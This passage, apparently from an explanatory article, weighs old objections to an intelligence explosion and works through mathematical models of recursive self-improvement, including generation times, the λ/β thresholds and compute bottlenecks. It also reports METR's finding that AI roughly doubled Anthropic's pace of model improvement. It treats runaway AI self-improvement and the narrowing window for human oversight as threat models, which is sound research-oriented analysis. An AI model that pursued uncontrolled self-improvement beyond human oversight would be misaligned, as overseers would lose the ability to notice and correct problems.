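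Data may still limit how far AI can improve itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The quality or quantity of data came up as a constraint in five of the interviews, and one scientist at a leading AI company thought data would set the upper limit on self-improvement. This concern is about running out of useful data, which is different from needing people to label it.

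### Advances stay within narrow tasks

Dubhashi and Lappin also stressed that the successes had come in specialised tasks, such as recognising images, and not in general learning that requires complex reasoning. The AI researcher Alan Bundy made the same point in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), published in the same issue of the Communications of the ACM. He gave the examples of a chess program, a self-driving car, a quiz champion and a Go program, each excellent at its own task and useless at the other three.

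In a published exchange with Bundy, a reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that four systems designed to be narrow proved little about the field. Bundy replied that general intelligence still looked distant and that people too easily extrapolate from spectacular success in one area to success everywhere.

The premise is now out of date as a description of AI. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the 2026 physics result that Clark described, is also general-purpose. Common sense, which Selman still listed as an unknown, is largely no longer an obstacle either. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A reader has to work out that "it" means the table, which today's language models do easily.

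Bundy's more careful forecast has done better. He expected the areas where AI succeeds to widen gradually and the areas where it is "incredibly dumb" to shrink without disappearing. AI's successes spread much faster than he implied, but its abilities remain uneven. He also argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to imagine AI moving up a single scale past the mouse and the human. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a later work of philosophy, takes up this doubt and points out that if intelligences cannot be ranked on one scale, intelligence can't be the thing that grows exponentially. The objection still applies to loose talk of machines a thousand times smarter than people, but Chalmers's version of the argument largely avoids it because it needs only some specific ability that improves itself.

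### Faster hardware does not bring intelligence

Kurzweil predicted the growth of AI partly from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Dubhashi and Lappin called this a misplaced analogy, because a faster processor doesn't by itself make a program more intelligent. Allen and Greaves said that someone would also have to write the software, which would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

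AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways developers could get the software. They could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The article argued that none was likely to work by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Dubhashi and Lappin gave a good example of why copying is difficult. Scientists had essentially mapped all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006, yet still understood little about how its simple brain works.

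The computer scientists were right about the worm, but AI developers took the third route and did not need to understand the brain first. Selman noted that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed data and several orders of magnitude more computing power to succeed. He took their success as evidence for roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the idea that enough computing power is the main thing AI needs.

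The sceptics were right that intelligence does not rise in step with transistor counts, as Thorstad's figures also show. But they underestimated how much ability developers could get by giving a learning program more computing power. Present-day doubters instead suggest that computing power may be too scarce. In 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, it came up as something that could limit the automation of AI research.

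### Progress comes in irregular spurts

Allen and Greaves argued that science advances through "unpredictable flashes of insight" separated by slow laboratory work, so nobody can extend a curve of past progress to predict when a breakthrough will come. Dubhashi and Lappin likewise wrote that AI progress had come in irregular, often unanticipated spurts and had not been exponential "in any meaningful sense".

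The history of deep learning partly supports the computer scientists' doubts. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted its success and that many had abandoned neural networks beforehand. But irregular progress isn't necessarily slow, and after 2009 the field moved faster than its own experts expected.

Progress on some measures has also become much more regular. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. At the time, that length was one or two hours. One researcher said that if the trend was real, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that forty-hour tasks were about five doublings away. The trend could still end, but researchers in 2011 had no comparable trend to extrapolate.

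The second part of Allen and Greaves's argument, the "complexity brake", has held up better. It holds that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. AI Impacts objected that this was too qualitative to support a date. Slow progress might or might not reach its goal by 2045, and the article gave no way to measure how fast progress was or how much remained to be done.

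Chollet made a similar claim more confidently, writing that scientific progress is "measurably linear" and that physics advanced about as much in 1950–2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified machine.

A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a self-improving machine with strong diminishing returns, whose speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows over time T roughly as T × log T. Between time 100 and time 1,000 it increases about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for straight-line growth. The machine keeps using its intelligence to improve itself, but there is no intelligence explosion. The post describes such diminishing returns in machine design as very plausible but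 not certain.

The old complexity brake has in effect become Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find, and it remains just as unsettled.

### No system works in a self-improvement loop

In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that learning algorithms did not "work in a recursive self-improvement loop as conceived of by Good's argument". At the time, people wrote the code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results. If their claim means that AI plays no part in AI research, it is now false, because programmers at companies such as Anthropic routinely use AI. In October 2026 Clark described a surge in Anthropic's code.

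The premise still holds if it means that no AI can take over the whole process and keep improving it. Field and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI systems "have not yet been able to recursively improve", evidently using the term in a strong sense.

Their interviews also show how expert doubt has changed. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them attributed the difficulty to validation, because a machine can easily produce a thousand ideas but may struggle to tell which are worth testing.

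The Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that AI cannot contribute anything original. It is weaker evidence about validation, because a computer can check a proof step by step but cannot determine which AI research will matter in five years.

These numbers come from a small and unrepresentative group. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People at the leading companies tended to see a clearer path to automation than academics did. Some company researchers said they had watched one old objection after another fail. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a motive to exaggerate. The survey can't establish what most experts believe, but it shows that informed people can accept the feedback loop and still doubt that it would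 cause an intelligence explosion.

### Intelligence depends on its environment

Chollet, as MIRI quotes him, thought that believers in an intelligence explosion imagined intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without changing anything around it. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, because most of human intelligence lies outside our heads in books, tools and institutions. On this view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, and a superhuman AI would be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

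Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world contains only a small, orderly subset of those problems. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, a sensible person expects heads again, but the theorem gives equal weight to imaginary worlds in which that expectation is useless. A method can therefore be very general in the real world without violating the theorem. This reply succeeds, and the broad abilities of current models make it even harder to argue from the theorem that AI is limited.

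The argument from high IQs is also weak. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, pointed out that human brains are all similar in size and design, so we can learn little from comparing people about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the smartest chimpanzee.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he said "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that clever agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. That growth disproves Chollet's broader claim that no complex real system grows exponentially. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion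 would follow, because an economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double.

Yudkowsky also imagined making AI researchers think a thousand times faster while leaving them with ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might become only fifty times faster. Even this defender of the intelligence explosion expected the researchers' environment to cancel most of the speedup, so the disagreement is about how much would remain.

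AI's best results so far come from problems whose whole environment can be run on a computer. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go and could play as many games as its hardware allowed. Lean can check a proof without a laboratory, a patient or a factory. These successes show that AI can progress very quickly when reliable feedback is easy to get, but they are weak evidence of how quickly it can progress in fields that have to wait for physical experiments. AI research falls in between. Much of it is programming, which a computer can test in minutes, but some ideas can only be confirmed by a large and expensive training run.

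### The danger is a mere logical possibility

Dubhashi and Lappin's last objection was that much, if not all, of the argument for existential danger from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, and a sensible response requires an estimate of the risk and some understanding of its cause. They thought scientists had both for climate change and neither for superintelligence. They were much more worried about AI taking people's jobs. Lappin has kept to this general view, and Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025) describes his latest book as separating "imagined dangers" from the real problems that AI is creating.

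Dubhashi and Lappin's complaint was reasonable in 2017 as a response to arguments that relied on a hypothetical machine turning everything into paper clips. It is less reasonable now that companies are trying to automate AI research and have systems that do parts of it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their concern is evidence that the danger deserves study, but it doesn't provide the estimate Dubhashi and Lappin asked for, and no one has a well-tested method for calculating the chance of a runaway.

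The missing estimate is also a problem for the sceptics. Dubhashi and Lappin admitted that it was difficult to compute a meaningful probability for the singularity, then judged it "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". They based that judgement largely on the state of AI in 2017. Anyone who still thinks the probability is tiny needs newer reasons, because labelled data and narrow tasks are no longer the obstacles they described.

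### A failed objection does not prove a runaway

Several arguments against an intelligence explosion have failed, which removes reasons for disbelief but does not show that an explosion will happen. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI likewise criticised Chollet's arguments without claiming to make the whole case for an explosion.

The outdated premises were mostly about what AI can do, such as whether a machine could learn without labels, work across many fields or help with AI research. A runaway also depends on how fast AI can improve, and so on how much each improvement contributes to the next. An AI might do all the programming at a leading company while each of its successors still needed a year of training on scarce computers. That would refute almost everything the 2017 sceptics said about the limits of AI, but a new successor would still arrive only once a year.

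*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes under recursive self-improvement processes that explode, processes that only multiply the speed of progress, and processes whose gains quickly fizzle out. Some members of the AAAI panel had asked for this kind of distinction in 2009. Impressive abilities are compatible with all of these outcomes.

The failed premises matter more for timing. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming", because they believed the necessary software would first require a deep understanding of the brain. Developers have since built systems that solve famous open problems without that understanding, so this reason for expecting a long wait no longer holds.

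## What would it take for self-improvement to run away?

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how much each improvement in AI adds to the next one and how soon the next one arrives. Nobody knows the right numbers to use, so the models can't forecast what will happen, but they show what conditions a runaway would require.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A stand for the ability of an AI system, measured on some scale. In the simplest model, the speed at which A grows depends on A itself:

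dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is how fast A is growing. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly a more able system speeds up its own improvement.

The percentage growth rate is the speed of growth divided by A, which comes to k × A^(r−1). When r is 1, the rate stays at k, so growth is exponential, like compound interest. When r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises. The system keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

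When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the last by the same proportion. These times add up to a finite total, as in Bess's series of 14, 7 and 3.5 years, so the model has a mathematical singularity.

Suppose r is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5t), where t is the time in years. A reaches 2 after one year, 4 after eighteen months and 8 after twenty-one months. At year 2 the formula divides by zero. With the same start and the same k, smaller values of r give very different results:

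| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | – |

After one year the three systems are still fairly close together.

### Where the exponent comes from

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives r a meaning. Applied to AI, with A as the amount of work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power, it reads:

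dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is how productive each of them is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many people, and is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they go only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 30%.

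With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls over time. This is Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find. In Jones's original account, technology kept growing exponentially because the population did too.

Automation changes L. Suppose AI does all the research and a company has an amount C of computing power. Doubling the efficiency of its AI lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so the number of AI researchers is C × A. Putting that in place of L gives:

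dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, everything in the bracket is constant and the equation reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and the model has a singularity. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and progress fades.

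Other economists compare λ and β as a ratio, which has to be above 1 for a runaway. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A ratio above 1 leads to a runaway only if nothing else prevents it.

This derivation is about efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not necessarily in the intelligence of any one system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

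The derivation also treats λ as fixed, however large the workforce gets. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. If λ never changes, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test one change before they knew what to try next.

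Trammell adds another factor, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, logs and memory. But economists have barely studied how fast this technology improves.

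### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations assume that a system improves continuously and uses each gain immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that this difference changes the mathematics a great deal.

Suppose every round takes exactly one year, and in each round the system adds the square of its current ability. Starting from 1, its ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. The version with rounds never does, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. No rate of improvement can produce a singularity if the rounds have a fixed length, or if they get shorter but never go below some minimum.

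A singularity therefore needs the generation time, the length of one round, to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

Ord sums this up in a theorem. When improvement comes in rounds, A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

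1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the rounds' times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above its starting level plus that total. But if infinitely many rounds finish by some date, such as year 4, and their total gain has no limit, A passes every level by then.

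Satisfying one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, which leads to some odd results. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 … of a year and each one multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, but there is no singularity. A singularity does occur in another example, where the nth round is very slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A.

If both start at 1, though, after four rounds and a little over two years the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second about 3. The second reaches its singularity after about a hundred years. So whether a model contains a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the process would be in its first decade.

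Continuous models can also grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity, but only within a narrow range of equations, such as dA/dt = A × log A. When improvement comes in rounds that have a minimum length, this kind of growth is the normal result as long as the gains grow fast enough. If an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would become enormous but would still be finite on every date. Many people would nevertheless take those first three months as a sign of an approaching singularity.

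### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of shrinking rounds. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. The AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the speed would be infinite.

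Hans Moravec later showed that each generation need not be twice as fast as the one before. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the total time is still finite. If it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity.

If each doubling must take at least three months, the doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, and then 3 every time. Computers become 32 times as fast in the first four years, after five doublings. From the fifth year on, there are four doublings a year, so speed grows 16-fold annually. This is ordinary exponential growth, and speed never becomes infinite. But it is still much faster than the old pace of one doubling every two years, which would have increased speed by only about 40% in the fifth year.

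Some minimum of this kind seems very likely. Ord notes that the loops in AI development run at very different speeds. Engineers can change the software around a model in seconds, while a better training method takes months and a new generation of chip-printing machines can take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably stop producing gains if the slow ones made no progress.

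Chan and colleagues consider training the most important bottleneck, since a single run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Nobody knows the limits of either method.

### A very fast explosion without a singularity

Ord expects a strong explosion to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. In the Solomonoff example with the three-month minimum, the second phase ends after less than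 four years.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. The available training data might lack information about many subjects, or neural networks might do much worse than a design nobody has found. An explosion could therefore end with systems far more capable than people at some things and still poor at others.

Ord also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster but didn't otherwise change the shape of the curve, society would go through a decade of AI progress every year. There would be much less time to notice problems in one generation of AI before the next arrived, and safety research and legislation might not speed up by as much. A six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead at the old rate of progress, making it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead of everyone else. A tenfold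 speedup could matter more for control than whether the curve would eventually reach infinity.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The derivation of r included researchers as the only input to research, but experiments also need computing power, which may be scarce. A shortage matters less if a company can easily replace experiments with thinking. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, better planning can make up for scarce chips. If σ is below 1, progress needs both thinking and experiments, and the scarcer one limits it.

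*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out what each case means for an explosion that comes from software alone, with the number of chips fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be larger than β, as already derived. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth can then run away only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case a fixed team of humans would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

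They then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can replace employees. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1, which would mean that a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

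Their second calculation counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As leading models grow, a test at close to full scale needs more chips, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages even while chips got cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms would not help, because they make the experiments and the full-scale models more efficient by the same factor, so the company can run no more full-scale tests than before.

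These data aren't enough to determine which calculation is right. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include employees who weren't researchers. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same size every year would do little harm, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the true share changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments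 stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the later paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

Much depends on whether small experiments can reliably predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research might improve these methods. If a test at a thousandth of full size were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests, and progress would speed up. But with σ below 1, a one-off improvement like this would only raise the ceiling on research effort, not remove it. For this bottleneck to go away, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

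### Loops through the rest of the economy

Companies can buy more chips if their AI earns more, which gives progress in AI a second way to feed back into itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

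Loops that are each too weak to cause a runaway can cause one together. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying its links. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.6%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They then adjust for how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and add up the loops. The threshold for a runaway is a total of 1. A software loop with an adjusted strength of 0.75 would be too weak alone, but if the loops through revenue, data and new chips added 0.3, the total would be 1.05. The loops through the economy are slower than the software loop because it takes years to build factories and power stations.

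*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that growth would become explosive once AI took over 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would only double, so most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary goods production, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere.

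In their most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. That result depends on several assumptions:

- AI can do all software research from the start, including whatever parts turn out to be hardest to automate.
- Plenty of output from the automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do.
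- Building chips and power stations causes no special delay.

According to Ord's theorem, a true singularity would also require the loop to speed up without limit. The six years are best read as an upper limit on how long the model can hold.

The second assumption probably matters most. If a product needs both an automated part and a human part, then once the automated part is abundant, more of it adds almost nothing, and the boost from AI trails off. Davidson and his colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks quickly enough, but automation would have to keep spreading quickly through the tasks that have resisted it so far. They add that an economy only just over the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. Likewise, the simple equation takes until year 40 to reach infinity when k is 0.5 and r is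 1.05.

### Loops between companies

Improvements also spread between organisations through published papers, shared software and people who change jobs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. It measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for problems getting harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1.

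Self-improvement can run away across two companies even if it would not in either one alone. Suppose a gain of 1 in either company leads to a further gain of 0.7 in the same company and 0.4 in the other. A company on its own would see its gains shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. But if both start with a gain of 1, each receives 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, which makes 1.1, and then 1.21 in the next cycle. A regulator who measured each company separately would miss the runaway growth.

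In one of Burtsev's simulations, three organisations that share much of their progress take 2.8 years to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and have shorter development cycles. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact figures mean little, but the simulation shows how openness could matter more than effort.

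Feedback that stays below the threshold can still bring superintelligence sooner. In another simulation, the number never rises above 1, but superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of 96.

### Why present measurements cannot settle it

Measuring r today is not enough to establish whether self-improvement will run away, for several reasons. The first is mathematical. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, including levels of ability that no system has reached yet, and slow growth can be followed by faster growth, or the reverse. Ord therefore concludes that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. A measured r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is some evidence against it.

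Small errors in estimating r also matter near the threshold. With k at 0.5, a system with r = 1.05 takes 4.3 years to become ten times as capable, and one with r = 0.95 takes 4.9 years, but only the first ever reaches infinity. Measures of AI ability are much too rough for anyone to tell such curves apart with any confidence.

The strength of the loop can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is currently below the threshold, but they also describe temporary "growth spurts". AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its own development than others. If the code that runs a model's calculations uses the chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that figure. Progress may look explosive while such gains last, then stall on the parts that AI can't improve. Progress could also accelerate if AI became able to do a task that had been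 holding everything else back.

Fast progress doesn't prove that a self-improvement loop is driving it. A company that triples its spending on chips and staff will improve its models quickly even if AI contributes nothing to the work. In Burtsev's model, a process that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary acceleration for some time. To tell the difference, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from the effect of the extra money and track that contribution through several generations of models.

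Finally, the answer can depend on what A measures. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. A goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes at that kind of task, which would be an achievement but wouldn't make the system infinitely intelligent. Ord thinks METR's measure, the length of task an AI can complete, is somewhat like this.

Cunningham and colleagues also model the gap in Chalmers's argument, where AI's skill at making AI more efficient runs away without a matching rise in its broader abilities. AI would not necessarily surpass people at everything else, but it might still become dangerous in fields such as hacking, where software can check the results.

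Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence. Companies know how long they take to design, train and test a model, and whether that time is falling. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report it.

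## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, where it now writes most of the code and models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. But rough estimates so far suggest that, even with this doubling in speed, the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

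### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

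The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

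The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

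The figure also falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. Most of the METR team estimated that the new rate was about twice the old one, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

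Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. A single jump might come from one good idea or one unusually large model. The newer internal models kept to the faster pace, which makes a lasting change more likely.

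### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and with AI they now try far more ideas.

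METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic could still have been using more compute every year, as long as the amount was growing no faster than before.

METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may well explain at least some of the earlier speedup across the industry. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to these models. People can speed up AI progress by finding a better way to train models, even without help from AI.

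By October 2026, AI was mostly helping people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that made METR think such contributions could come soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

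### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR complained.

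There is some reason to worry about what stays private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

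METR's access had other limits. Its researchers didn't try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

The benchmark result is still the strongest public evidence that AI research has sped up, because it measures the models the research produced. However, it applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Progress may not have sped up as much on work where people disagree about what a good answer looks like.

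### More code is not the same as more progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in engineers' productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does things nobody would previously have thought worth the time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Without Claude, Anthropic probably would not have had an engineer spend four years on it, so counting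 it as four years of progress would be misleading.

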